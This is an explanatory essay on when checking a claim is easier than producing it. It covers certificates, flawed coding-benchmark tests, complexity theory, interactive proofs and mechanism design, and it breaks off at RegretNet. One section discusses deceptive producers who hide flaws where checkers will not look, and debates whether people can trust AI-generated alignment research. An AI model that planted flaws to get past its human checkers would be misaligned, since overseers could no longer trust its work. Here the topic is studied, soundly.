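# When checking is easier than producing for empirical and policy claims

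## What it means for checking to be easier than producing

Finding an answer and confirming that it is right can take very different amounts of work. Cryptographers rely on this difference to keep messages secret, and computer scientists have built a branch of theory around it. AI researchers argue about it because it affects how far people can trust the output of machines. Most of the familiar examples come from puzzles, mathematics and programming, and they may not show how hard it is to check claims about economies, societies and policies.

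Checking an answer can be easier than producing it, about as hard, or harder. Someone solving a Sudoku may try and discard many candidates for a single cell, but anyone can check the finished grid by confirming that the printed clues are still there and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 once. The obvious way to check the sum of two 900-digit numbers is to add them again, which takes about as long as the first time. It takes a few seconds to propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but researchers would need years to find out whether it benefits the general population. All three examples come from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), a short essay by the AI researcher Jason Wei that is the source of much of the subject's current vocabulary.

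### Producers, checkers and certificates

The *producer* is the person or system that arrives at a claim, and the *checker* is the one that decides whether to accept it. *Checking effort* is the time, money, data and skill the checker needs, relative to what the producer needed to arrive at the claim. A month-long check is low effort if the original work took ten years, while an hour-long check is high effort if the claim was made up in a few minutes.

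Producers can make a claim easier to check by supplying a *certificate*, something that lets a checker confirm the claim without redoing the work or knowing how it was done. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. It can also supply the integers 4 and −5, which satisfy 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The checker confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Together these prove the claim, because any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18.

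*A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2013) examines this kind of certificate in LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. One of LEDA's harder algorithms finds the largest possible set of linked pairs in a network such that no member belongs to two pairs. The description of the algorithm and its code fills 15 pages, and the checker fits on one. When Alkassar and colleagues set out to prove the checker correct, they found that it never confirmed that the proposed pairs were actually linked in the network. Trusting the answer had meant trusting a faulty checker, though the checker was short enough for someone to find the mistake. A rejection is also less informative than an acceptance here, since either the answer or the certificate may be wrong.

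Some answers can be checked without a separate certificate. Cook points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that if someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and asks for the factors, finding them is practically impossible, but confirming a correct answer takes a split second.

Outside mathematics, checkers sometimes accept false claims and reject true ones. Software offers unusually good measurements of both errors. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real programming problems with automated tests that check whether an AI system's proposed fix works. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of the software projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests. They would have rejected about half of the passing fixes, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their judgments. The adjustment was large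 because the same maintainers, without being told the source, accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had actually adopted. Part of the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments arises because a fix can work without being fit to adopt. Many of the rejected fixes solved the problem but had poor style.

The tests also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because AI models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which comes to about a sixth of the whole set. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions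 never mentioned, and others check so little that incomplete fixes pass. The company withdrew its recommendation. The error rates were this high even though programmers can run a test suite in minutes and as often as they like, which is more than most people who assess policy claims can do.

### Wei's five properties

People can make checking easier by doing some work beforehand, which Wei regards as one of the most important facts about the asymmetry. Checking an answer to a competition problem is trivial with an answer key. Reading a stranger's code for errors is tedious, but a good test suite does much of the checking quickly. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the request is "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players confirms some answers, but the obscure ones still have to be looked up.

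In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested how much reference answers help a grader. They had language models grade answers to hard mathematics problems and measured agreement with the correct grades on a scale where 1 is perfect. A model with 671 billion parameters scored 0.72 without the reference answers, while a model about one four-hundredth its size scored 0.97 with them. However, a reference answer does not always help. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, looking for a loop is easier than comparing the drawing with somebody else's.

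Someone has to write the answer key, which is worth the effort when there will be thousands of answers to the same question, as in an examination or the training of an AI model. A policy question usually comes up only once, about one scheme in one place, so writing a key would mean answering the question itself.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The essay breaks verifiability into five properties. One problem that has all five, according to Wei, is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side one. The table compares this problem with an ordinary policy claim.

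| Property | What it requires | Packing 11 hexagons | "This job-training scheme raises earnings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Only once people have settled whose earnings, over what period, compared with what |
| Fast to verify | A few seconds per solution | Yes | No; effects on earnings take months or years to appear |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions at the same time | Yes | Hardly; each scheme needs its own participants and its own comparison group |
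| Low noise | The check tracks the quality of the solution closely | Yes | No; earnings also move with the local economy, health and luck |
| Continuous reward | Solutions are easy to rank | Yes, by size | Yes in principle, by money gained per participant |

The job-training claim clearly has one of the five properties, can gain another through careful wording, and lacks the other three. This is nearly the reverse of the usual AI benchmark, which by Wei's account has the first four and often lacks the last. Even the ranking of training schemes is less useful than it looks, because it relies on noisy estimates.

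Low noise is probably the property that matters most to someone deciding whether to believe a claim, and a check can have the other properties without it. Multiple-choice grading is objective, instant and highly scalable, but in the experiment by Chandak and colleagues its verdicts had an agreement of only 0.26 with the correct grades for freely written answers, mostly because models picked the right option for questions they could not answer without seeing the options. Checking the claim about the training scheme is noisy for a more basic reason, which is that the claim compares what participants earned with what they would have earned otherwise, and nobody observes the latter. Preparation can help here too. If the agency hands out places by lottery and records everyone's earnings, a later checker has a fair comparison. But the agency has to arrange this before the scheme starts, and it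 may well cost more than writing the claim.

### Wentworth's objection

Cases like the diet may not be exceptions to a general rule that checking is easier. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that there is no such rule. His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop instead of running for ever. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it halts. The classic argument for this goes back to Alan Turing. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict, stopping if the verdict is "runs for ever" and looping for ever if it is "halts". The procedure would therefore be wrong about that program.

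Wentworth argues that the common intuition that checking is easier than solving rests on a biased sample. People who think about this tend to have in mind the problems that computer scientists call NP, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. Finding that checking is easier than solving is much less impressive when the problems were selected for being easy to check.

Readers of the post raised several objections, the best of which concern what the producer should give the checker. One commenter observed that a checker need not rule on every case. A sensible producer asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall makes one of twelve inches, and if the pile exceeds six inches by only a millionth of an inch, the customer can ask for a taller one instead of looking for a better ruler. Likewise, a customer offered a program that halts only if ordinary arithmetic contains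 a contradiction can ask for a different program. Another commenter complained that the producer in Wentworth's example had supplied a program without the certificate the checker needed, an argument that it halts. A third noted that trivial programs are also trivial to check, since a program with no loops and no calls to itself must stop.

These replies seem right, though incomplete. Wentworth's example compares an unusually easy kind of production with an unusually hard kind of checking. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026), a paper on formal languages, makes a related point about grammar. It argues that producing a random grammatical sentence is easy but useless, that producing one with a given meaning can be as hard as analysing one, and that the real difference between the two jobs is that the analyst can't choose the input. Similarly, writing a payroll system that halts is harder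 than writing any program that halts. A checker who can send work back also has some choice of input, which the halting problem doesn't allow.

Choosing a clearer specimen is possible only where any good one will do. A customer who needs a program that halts has no reason to prefer an obscure one. But a ministry that wants to know whether its training scheme raised earnings can't substitute a scheme that is easier to evaluate. It can reject a muddled evaluation and ask for a better documented one, but that won't change the small number of participants or the recession that began halfway through.

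Wentworth returned to the subject in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), this time with household goods. He argues that a few days of research on almost any object in the house would show it to be bad in ways that the buyer never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers cannot see. A commenter answered that this is evidence against "checking is easy", whereas the claim in dispute is "checking is easier than producing". Hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against the second claim only if the owner could build a better refrigerator more easily than find the flaws. This distinction is a good one, and it defends the second claim against Wentworth's example. It helps less when someone has to decide whether to rely on a policy claim, because that person needs a check that is feasible, not merely easier than the original research.

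In the same discussion, Wentworth gives an example closer to empirical work, a biology paper that reports a role for a certain protein in inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for made-up data or suspicious statistics, but the paper alone does not contain enough information to tell whether the result is basically correct. Most claims about policy have the same problem. Faster computers would not help, because the checker is missing information. With the 900-digit sum, the checker has everything necessary and only has to do the work.

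### Producers who want to deceive

So far the producer has been honest. An honest producer's mistakes fall more or less anywhere, including the places where a checker looks first. Someone who wants to mislead puts the flaw where the checker is least likely to look, and only needs one such place, while the checker has to cover all of them. Peer review looks cheap partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If a missed error carried the death penalty, one participant in the halting thread remarked, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. (The reply was that nobody would feel competent to write one either.)

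The difficulty of finding hidden flaws arguably matters less than it seems. Finding a flaw may be hard, but confirming it is usually easy once someone has pointed it out. The commenter who argued this had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs with concealed misbehaviour, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once they were explained. A second checker hired to look for flaws could therefore help the first a good deal. For many purposes, a fair chance of catching a cheat is also enough, since it makes cheating not worth the risk. Others in the thread objected that fixing reported flaws one by one never shows that none remain. Work that a checker wrongly believes they understand is more dangerous than work that confuses them, because they can refuse the confusing work but may approve the work they have misread.

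Much of this argument took place among people worried about AI, because if AI systems come to give answers that their evaluators could not have produced, people can still rely on the answers they are able to check. Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* lists "evaluation is easier than generation" among its reasons for optimism, and treats it as a very general principle that applies to alignment research too. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more selective, and expects AI-produced research to be easiest to trust where experiments or formal methods can test it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, is more pessimistic. It argues that on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, an AI system that isn't trying to deceive anyone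 could still produce research containing errors that its human checkers consistently miss.

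## What complexity theory says about checking, and where the comparison stops

Wentworth's objection draws on complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives the growth rates behind Cook's factoring example. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about $n^2$ steps, while factoring an n-digit number by the fastest known method takes roughly $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps.

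Theorists call a method efficient if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Exponential functions such as $2^n$ eventually grow much faster. Going from 50 items to 51 raises $n^2$ by 4% but doubles $2^n$. The dividing line is crude, since a method that takes $n^{10000}$ steps counts as efficient even though nobody could use it. Aaronson defends it because polynomial-time methods have usually turned out to be practical and exponential ones usually haven't.

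### Budget cuts and the classes P, NP and coNP

Suppose a government runs ten programmes that cost 7, 12, 19, 23, 31, 38, 44, 52, 61 and 73 million pounds a year. It has to save exactly £150 million by closing some of them entirely. (The target has to be exact, because otherwise closing everything would always work.) An official proposes closing the programmes that cost 7, 38, 44 and 61 million. A checker can confirm this by adding four numbers. Finding those four was more work, because each programme can be kept or closed, which makes $2^{10}$ = 1,024 possible sets.

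Whether four given closures save £150 million is a question in P, the class of problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. Whether any set of closures saves exactly £150 million is a question in NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every true "yes" has a certificate that a checker can confirm in polynomial time, and no certificate passes when the answer is "no". Here the certificate is the set of closures. Everything in P is also in NP, since a checker who can solve the problem doesn't need a certificate. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. If they are the same, anyone who can efficiently check answers to a problem of this kind can also efficiently find them.

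The hardest problems in NP are the *NP-complete* ones, which include generalised Sudoku and the budget problem above, known as Subset Sum. An efficient method for any one of them would give an efficient method for every problem in NP.

"No set of closures saves exactly £150 million" belongs to coNP, the counterpart of NP in which a short certificate shows that a false claim is false. One set that adds up to 150 refutes the claim, but confirming it may mean trying all 1,024 sets. This is a *one-sided check*, which can show that a claim is wrong but not that it is right, or the reverse. A faster search splits the programmes into two groups of five, lists the 32 possible totals for each group, and looks for a pair that adds up to the target. But with 100 programmes, each group has about $10^{15}$ totals.

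Nobody knows whether every true claim in coNP has a short certificate, and most theorists expect that some don't. But some claims do have one. For example, if every programme cost a multiple of £3 million, no set of closures could save exactly £100 million, and a checker could confirm this by dividing each cost and the £100 million target by £3 million.

### Plans that survive every scenario, and expected losses

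Governments also want plans that still work after a recession, a flood or a strike. Suppose ten such events may or may not happen next year, which makes 1,024 scenarios. Someone claims that some set of closures keeps the deficit under its limit in all of them. Naming the set is no longer enough, because the checker still has to confirm that it works in every scenario. A scenario in which the plan fails refutes the plan but not the claim, since another plan might work. To refute the claim, someone would have to find, for each of the 1,024 plans, a scenario in which it fails. Theorists place claims of the form "some plan works in every scenario" at the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*. NP and coNP make up the first level, and each further switch between "some" and "every" adds another level.

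The form of a claim can make it look harder to check than it is. If every event can only raise the deficit, the worst scenario is all ten happening, so the checker needs to look only at that one. Checking is difficult when events partly offset each other, as in a recession that cuts both tax revenue and the interest on government debt.

Calculating an expected loss raises a different difficulty, because it can require counting solutions instead of finding one. Suppose a town's flood defences have ten pumps, and each fails with a probability of one half. If every failure costs a fixed amount, ten multiplications give the expected loss. But if the town floods only when certain combinations of pumps fail, the calculation depends on how many of the 1,024 combinations cause a flood. Finding one such combination proves that a flood is possible but gives very little information about how likely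 it is. Problems that ask for the number of solutions to an NP problem form the class #P, pronounced "sharp P". Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, notes in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the whole polynomial hierarchy reduces to #P. Someone who could get exact counts on demand could therefore efficiently settle every question built from "some" and "every" at any fixed level of the hierarchy.

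Counting solutions can be hard even where finding one is easy. If there are as many applicants as posts, and each applicant is qualified for some of the posts, efficient methods can find a way to fill every post if one exists. The number of ways to do it is called the permanent, and computing it is as hard as any problem in #P. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of a general $n$-by-$n$ table of numbers. The best known method takes about $2^n$ operations, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Fortnow warns that the result doesn't settle the question for ordinary computers, which work on individual bits and may be able to do things that pure arithmetic can't.

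Few policies depend on an exact count, however. A checker who draws 1,000 random scenarios can usually estimate the probability of a flood to within about three percentage points. This works badly for rare disasters. A sample of that size has about a 90% chance of missing an event that happens once in 10,000 scenarios, even if that event accounts for most of the expected loss.

### Certificates that nothing better exists

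"No plan is better than this one" is a claim about every alternative, so it looks like the hard side of coNP. But many claims of this kind have short certificates. Suppose an employment agency can offer x hundred training places and y hundred subsidised jobs. It values the benefits at £3 million per hundred training places and £2 million per hundred subsidised jobs, so it wants to make 3x + 2y as large as possible. Neither x nor y can be negative, and the agency has to respect these limits:

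- caseworkers: x + y ≤ 4
- budget, in units of £100,000: x + 3y ≤ 6
- classrooms: x ≤ 3

A plan with 300 training places and 100 subsidised jobs, or (3,1), respects all the limits and brings £11 million. No permitted plan can bring more. Doubling the caseworker limit gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and adding the classroom limit gives 3x + 2y ≤ 11, where the left-hand side is the agency's benefit in millions of pounds. The certificate consists of the multipliers: 2 for caseworkers, 0 for the budget and 1 for classrooms.

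Problems like this one, with a linear goal and linear limits, are called linear programs. Multiplying the limits by any non-negative numbers a, b and c and adding them up gives

(a + b + c)x + (a + 3b)y ≤ 4a + 6b + 3c.

If a + b + c is at least 3 and a + 3b is at least 2, the left-hand side is at least as large as the benefit, so the right-hand side is a ceiling on what any plan can achieve. Finding the lowest such ceiling is itself a linear program, called the *dual* of the original. The duality theorem states that whenever a linear program has a best plan, the lowest ceiling equals that plan's benefit. The producer can therefore always supply a best plan and multipliers whose ceiling equals the plan's benefit, and the checker only has to do arithmetic. Efficient methods can also solve linear programs from scratch, so the certificate saves less work here than in the budget problem. Its main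 advantage is that the checker doesn't have to trust the software that found the plan.

A fifth caseworker would add nothing, because the budget also runs out at (3,1). Economists often read the multipliers as prices, but here a multiplier of 2 would wrongly value that caseworker at £2 million. Two-thirds of the budget limit plus seven-thirds of the classroom limit certifies the £11 million equally well, and it gives caseworkers a price of zero.

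The theorem also stops working when choices are all-or-nothing, as the programme closures are. Suppose there are nine possible sites for a clinic, and any two are too close together for the government to build on both, so it can build only one clinic. Combining the 36 pairwise limits gives a ceiling of 4.5 clinics. No choice of multipliers gives a lower ceiling, because half a clinic on every site, 4.5 in total, would satisfy all the limits.

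### Checking by asking random questions

A certificate is a single message from producer to checker. A checker who can ask randomly chosen questions can confirm much more. Aaronson illustrates this with Merlin, an untrustworthy wizard with unlimited computing power, and King Arthur, who has an ordinary mind. Merlin claims that two large networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of one network's points would turn it into the other. Arthur can't try every relabelling, so he secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles its labels, and asks Merlin which network it came from. If the networks differ, Merlin can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy could have come from either, and Merlin can only guess. If Arthur repeats the test twenty times, the chance that Merlin guesses right every time is less than one in a million.

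This only works if Merlin can't see Arthur's choice. Arthur also can't use the result to convince anyone else, since a list of twenty correct answers proves nothing to someone who suspects the two agreed on them beforehand. That would be a drawback for a finance ministry, which has to persuade a parliament as well as itself.

Random questions can also verify an expected loss. Suppose the loss in millions of pounds is 5a + 3b + 4ab, where a is 1 if the river floods and 0 if it doesn't, and b is 1 if the pumps fail and 0 if they don't. Each has a probability of one half, independently of the other. A consultant says that the losses in the four scenarios add up to 20, which makes the expected loss £5 million. With two risks the checker could simply add 0, 5, 3 and 12. With fifty risks there would be about $10^{15}$ scenarios, so the checker needs a shortcut, known as the sum-check protocol:

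1. The checker asks for the total over both values of b, as a formula in a. The consultant answers 14a + 3. Putting in 0 and 1 for a gives 3 and 17, which add up to 20 as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random number, say 7, and puts it in for a, which gives 101. The checker then asks for the loss when a is 7, as a formula in b. The consultant answers 31b + 35. Putting in 0 and 1 for b gives 35 and 66, which add up to 101.
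3. The checker picks another random number, say 4, and puts it in for b, which gives 159. Finally the checker works out the original loss formula with a = 7 and b = 4. This also gives 159, so the checker accepts.

A river can't flood 7 times over, but the formula still has a value at 7, and the checker can use such values to catch a lie. To claim a total of 24, the consultant would have to give a formula other than 14a + 3. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker draws from a million numbers, the false formula will almost certainly give a false value at the number drawn. The consultant then has to defend that value in the next round, and in the end the checker's own calculation exposes it. Each extra risk adds one round, so fifty risks take fifty rounds. The consultant still has to add up all the scenarios.

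Interactive proofs of this kind can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include the whole polynomial hierarchy and exact counting. Aaronson also describes proofs written in a special format, which a checker can trust after reading only 10 or 20 randomly chosen bits. In another type of proof he describes, the checker questions two producers who can't communicate with each other. Researchers have since adapted these ideas to claims about data sets and to debates between AI systems.

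### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Nobody has proved that finding solutions to NP problems is harder than checking them. P versus NP was still open in December 2026, when Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. Fortnow believes P and NP differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in this lifetime, "by man or machine". A reader replied that such confidence is hard to justify because AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematical research in months.

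Until October 2026 many theorists believed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, there is some fixed c > 0 for which every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. 3-SAT is the NP-complete problem of making n yes-or-no choices that satisfy a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three things (for example, "close the clinic, or keep the bus route, or raise the fee"). Before the refutation, the best known method took about $1.307^n$ steps, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems. For 100 choices that is about $4 \times 10^{11}$ steps, compared with about $10^{30}$ for trying every combination.

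AI models at two companies independently proved the hypothesis false. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's method as a polynomial multiplied by

$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its method on 16 October with no human input. Here $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. Both methods also count the solutions, and both companies wrote versions of their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

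The exponent shrinks extremely slowly relative to n. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring constants, the fraction log log n/√log n is 0.97 for a million choices and falls to 0.5 only at $2^{256}$ choices, a number with 78 digits. Stefan Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates from OpenAI's own settings that the method remains an exhaustive search until there are at least $2^{131071}$ choices and conditions, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the method will ever beat the technique behind today's practical 3-SAT software. The result also doesn't speed up the budget problem, because translating Subset Sum into 3-SAT adds so many choices that the saving disappears. The best methods for Subset Sum still take roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps.

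The gap between solving and checking 3-SAT is smaller than theorists thought, but only for problems too large to ever arise in practice. Every known method for solving it still needs more than polynomial time, while a checker can confirm a solution by reading through the conditions once.

The refutation may matter more for how much people should trust beliefs about hardness. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes from two years earlier on why people believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis and two similar conjectures about more tractable problems. One reason was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed. All three conjectures were refuted within a month. People give the same reason for believing that P ≠ NP, but Gasarch finds it more compelling that an efficient method for a single NP-complete problem would solve everything in NP. According to the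 old notes, the other conjectures unfortunately had no such theorem supporting them. This is some reason to think P ≠ NP is safer than they were, though it isn't a proof.

### Worst cases, uncertain inputs and the wrong question

Complexity classes describe how hard the worst cases become as problems grow, and a government may never meet those cases. The ten programmes each cost a whole number of millions and £360 million in total, so only 361 totals are possible. A clerk can go through the programmes one at a time and mark which totals they can make. For 100 programmes costing £5 billion in total, this takes about half a million steps, which a laptop does in well under a second. The finished list shows whether any set of closures works, so it can confirm that none does as easily as that one does. Subset Sum is hard only when the amounts have so many digits that the list becomes far too long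 to write out.

Fortnow makes a similar point about NP as a whole. P could equal NP through a method too slow to use, and even if P ≠ NP, software could still work well on the problems people care about. Aaronson answers the general criticism by pointing out that modern cryptography relies on problems that are hard on average, and that almost all complexity theorists believe such problems exist. This is a good reason not to assume that practical problems are easy, but a budgeting problem need not be hard in the way that breaking a code is.

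A more serious difference is that in complexity theory the checker starts with a complete and correct statement of the problem. The sum 7 + 38 + 44 + 61 = 150 is certain, but the £44 million saving from closing one of the programmes is only a forecast. If that programme provides home care, and closing it adds £10 million to hospital costs, the four closures save £140 million, and the checker would not discover this by redoing the addition.

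Adding up the closures is a *model-relative check*, which confirms that a number follows from a stated model and its inputs but not that the model is right. The certificate for the employment agency has the same limitation. It proves that no plan brings more than £11 million if the agency has valued the training places and subsidised jobs correctly, and those values come from the kind of evaluation that is hard to check. A little more arithmetic can sometimes show which errors matter. If subsidised jobs are worth £2 million per hundred, the plan (3,1) remains best as long as a hundred training places are worth at least about £670,000. The agency could have overestimated the value of training places fourfold and still chosen the right plan, though the £11 million total would be too high.

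The definition of NP also guarantees that no certificate for a false claim will pass, whereas evidence about the world can support a false claim by luck, as when a useless training scheme gets a favourable evaluation.

Finally, someone has to judge whether the formal question is the one people care about. A government that wants to save £150 million probably wants to borrow less. Closing a tax office would help it save the money but increase its borrowing. Even mathematicians face this problem. Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to read the statement and decide whether it means what it should. Szeider did this for OpenAI's refutation and found that the statement was right, although for a slightly weaker bound than the one in the paper.

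The comparison with complexity theory works best where people wrote the rules. An auction or a school admissions procedure can be specified completely, so a checker can sometimes prove what it will do with any set of bids or preferences. Predicting how self-interested participants will behave can still be computationally hard.

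## Market and matching rules whose properties can be proved or refuted

*Mechanism design*, a branch of economics, studies auctions and school admissions. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what participants report, such as bids or rankings, into an outcome, such as a sale or a list of school places. The designer can't see what participants want, and participants may lie if lying helps them. The designer therefore tries to choose rules that lead to a good outcome even when participants act in their own interest.

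### Three students and three schools

Suppose schools A, B and C have one place each. Three students rank the schools, and the schools rank the students, for example by how near each student lives. School C's ranking doesn't affect the results below.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student s1 | A | B | C |
| Student s2 | A | C | B |
| Student s3 | B | A | C |
| School A | s2 | s1 | s3 |
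| School B | s1 | s3 | s2 |

One way to assign the places is *deferred acceptance*, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Students apply to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. A school can drop the student it kept if one it ranks higher applies later.

1. s1 and s2 apply to A, and s3 applies to B. A keeps s2 and rejects s1.
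2. s1 applies to B, which ranks s1 above s3 and drops s3.
3. s3 applies to A, which keeps s2.
4. s3 applies to C, which has a free place.

The result is s1 at B, s2 at A and s3 at C. An assignment is *stable* if no student and school would both prefer each other to what they have. A checker has to look at the six pairs that are not matched. Neither pair with s2 is a problem, because s2 has their first choice. s1 prefers B to C, which rules out s1 and C. s1 would rather have A, and s3 would rather have A or B, but in each case the school has a student it ranks higher. The assignment is therefore stable. With 1,000 students and 50 schools, a checker would have at most 50,000 pairs to look at, and still wouldn't need to know how anyone had arrived at the assignment.

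Boston's public schools used to assign places by *immediate acceptance*, often called the Boston rule, in which every acceptance is final. In the first round, A takes s2 and B takes s3. B is already full when s1 applies, so s1 ends up at C. This matching is unstable because s1 prefers B to C and B ranks s1 above s3, and that one pair is enough to refute the claim that the rule always produces a stable matching. s1 could also have done better by lying and ranking B first, because B would then have chosen s1 over s3.

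Under deferred acceptance, s1 loses nothing by trying A first. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) describes rejections under this rule as safe, and notes that this safety was a key argument for replacing Boston's old rule.

### Ruling out every possible lie

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Anyone can show that the Boston rule is not strategy-proof by running it twice, once with s1's honest ranking and once with the lie. Confirming that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof is harder because it requires ruling out a profitable lie in every possible set of reports.

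With three schools, each student has six possible rankings, so three students have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of true preferences. In each combination, each student could submit any of five false rankings, which makes 3,240 comparisons. A computer can do these instantly, but they cover only one set of school rankings. Allowing the three schools to have any rankings raises the number of comparisons to about 700,000. With ten schools, each student has about 3.6 million possible rankings, so ten students have about $4 \times 10^{65}$ combinations.

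A proof can replace all this work. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins a single item but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth v to a bidder and the highest rival bid is m. Any bid above m wins the item at price m, for a gain of v − m, and any bid below m gains nothing. The bidder therefore wants to win if v is greater than m and to lose if v is smaller. Bidding v achieves both, whatever m is. If v equals m, winning and losing are worth the same. The argument covers any number of bidders and any amounts of money, and a reader can check it in a minute or two.

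Bidding truthfully is the best strategy in a second-price auction because a bid decides whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay. The argument for deferred acceptance is longer, and Alvin Roth published it in 1982. His theorem shows that students cannot gain by misreporting their rankings when they are the ones proposing, though schools sometimes can.

### Checking an equilibrium

When a rule isn't strategy-proof, economists often predict its outcome by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no participant could do better by changing only their own. Suppose that under the Boston rule s1 ranks B first while s2 and s3 report honestly. These rankings give the same assignment as deferred acceptance. Checking that they are an equilibrium means trying each student's five other rankings, 15 in all. s2 already has their first choice. s1 could do better only by getting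 A, which prefers s2. s3 ends up at C with any ranking, because A and B each admit a student they prefer to s3.

Finding an equilibrium can be much harder than checking one. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players may choose at random, but his proof gives no efficient way to find it. The problem is complete for the class PPAD, whose problems always have solutions for a similar reason. An efficient method for finding equilibria would therefore give efficient methods for every other problem in the class, and researchers take this as evidence that the problem is hard.

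A correct equilibrium can still be a poor prediction. *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2015) points out that games usually have more than one equilibrium, so participants would have to coordinate. s1 also has to guess what the others will report. If s2 had applied to C first, s1 would have got A by being honest and lost it by lying. Strategy-proof rules are attractive partly because they make this guesswork unnecessary.

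### Proofs that a computer checks

The proof for the second-price auction is unusually short. For more complicated mechanisms, Barthe and colleagues propose giving participants a formal proof as a certificate. The designer writes the mechanism as a program that calculates one participant's payoff, then compares a run in which the participant reports honestly with one in which they report anything at all. If the honest payoff is always at least as high, the participant can't gain by misreporting. The designer needs expertise to build the proof, but participants can check it on their own computers without understanding it.

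They used this method for the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism (VCG), which extends the second-price auction to many items by charging each bidder for the loss their presence causes the others. They also used it for a procedure that turns any algorithm into a mechanism under which honesty is best on average. This guarantee is weaker than strategy-proofness, because the average depends on knowing how the other participants' preferences are distributed. Software proved most of the steps automatically, and the researchers completed a few difficult ones themselves.

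AI has since made such proofs much easier to write. In 2026, two independent projects, both called EconCSLib, published libraries of them written in Lean. *EconCSLib* by Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026) contains more than 1,300 results, including proofs about the second-price auction, VCG and deferred acceptance. Their experts choose the definitions and check that each formal statement has the intended meaning, since small changes in assumptions can make a theorem false.

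The other library relies more on AI. In *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) reports fully formalising 20 research papers, including Gale and Shapley's and Roth's, without writing any Lean by hand. At list prices, the AI use for the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost about $16,000. Garg says the main bottleneck is confirming that the formal statements match those in the papers, which is where most of the errors occur. For example, the AI sometimes assumes something it was supposed to prove.

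People had reviewed only 10 of the 704 statements in the 20 finished papers, and none of the 36 in the two classic papers on matching. An AI reviewer had checked all of them, but Garg warns that it may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote them. The exercise has still turned up unstated assumptions, incorrect proofs of true theorems, and a bound that seems to be missing a factor of two, though no fatal mistakes so far.

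### Mechanisms designed by AI

Nobody knows the revenue-maximising auction for most sales of several different items, so researchers have trained neural networks to design one. RegretNet, the best-known system, takes the bids and calculates who gets what and how much they pay. Its training rewards revenue and penalises *regret*, the most that a bidder could gain by lying:

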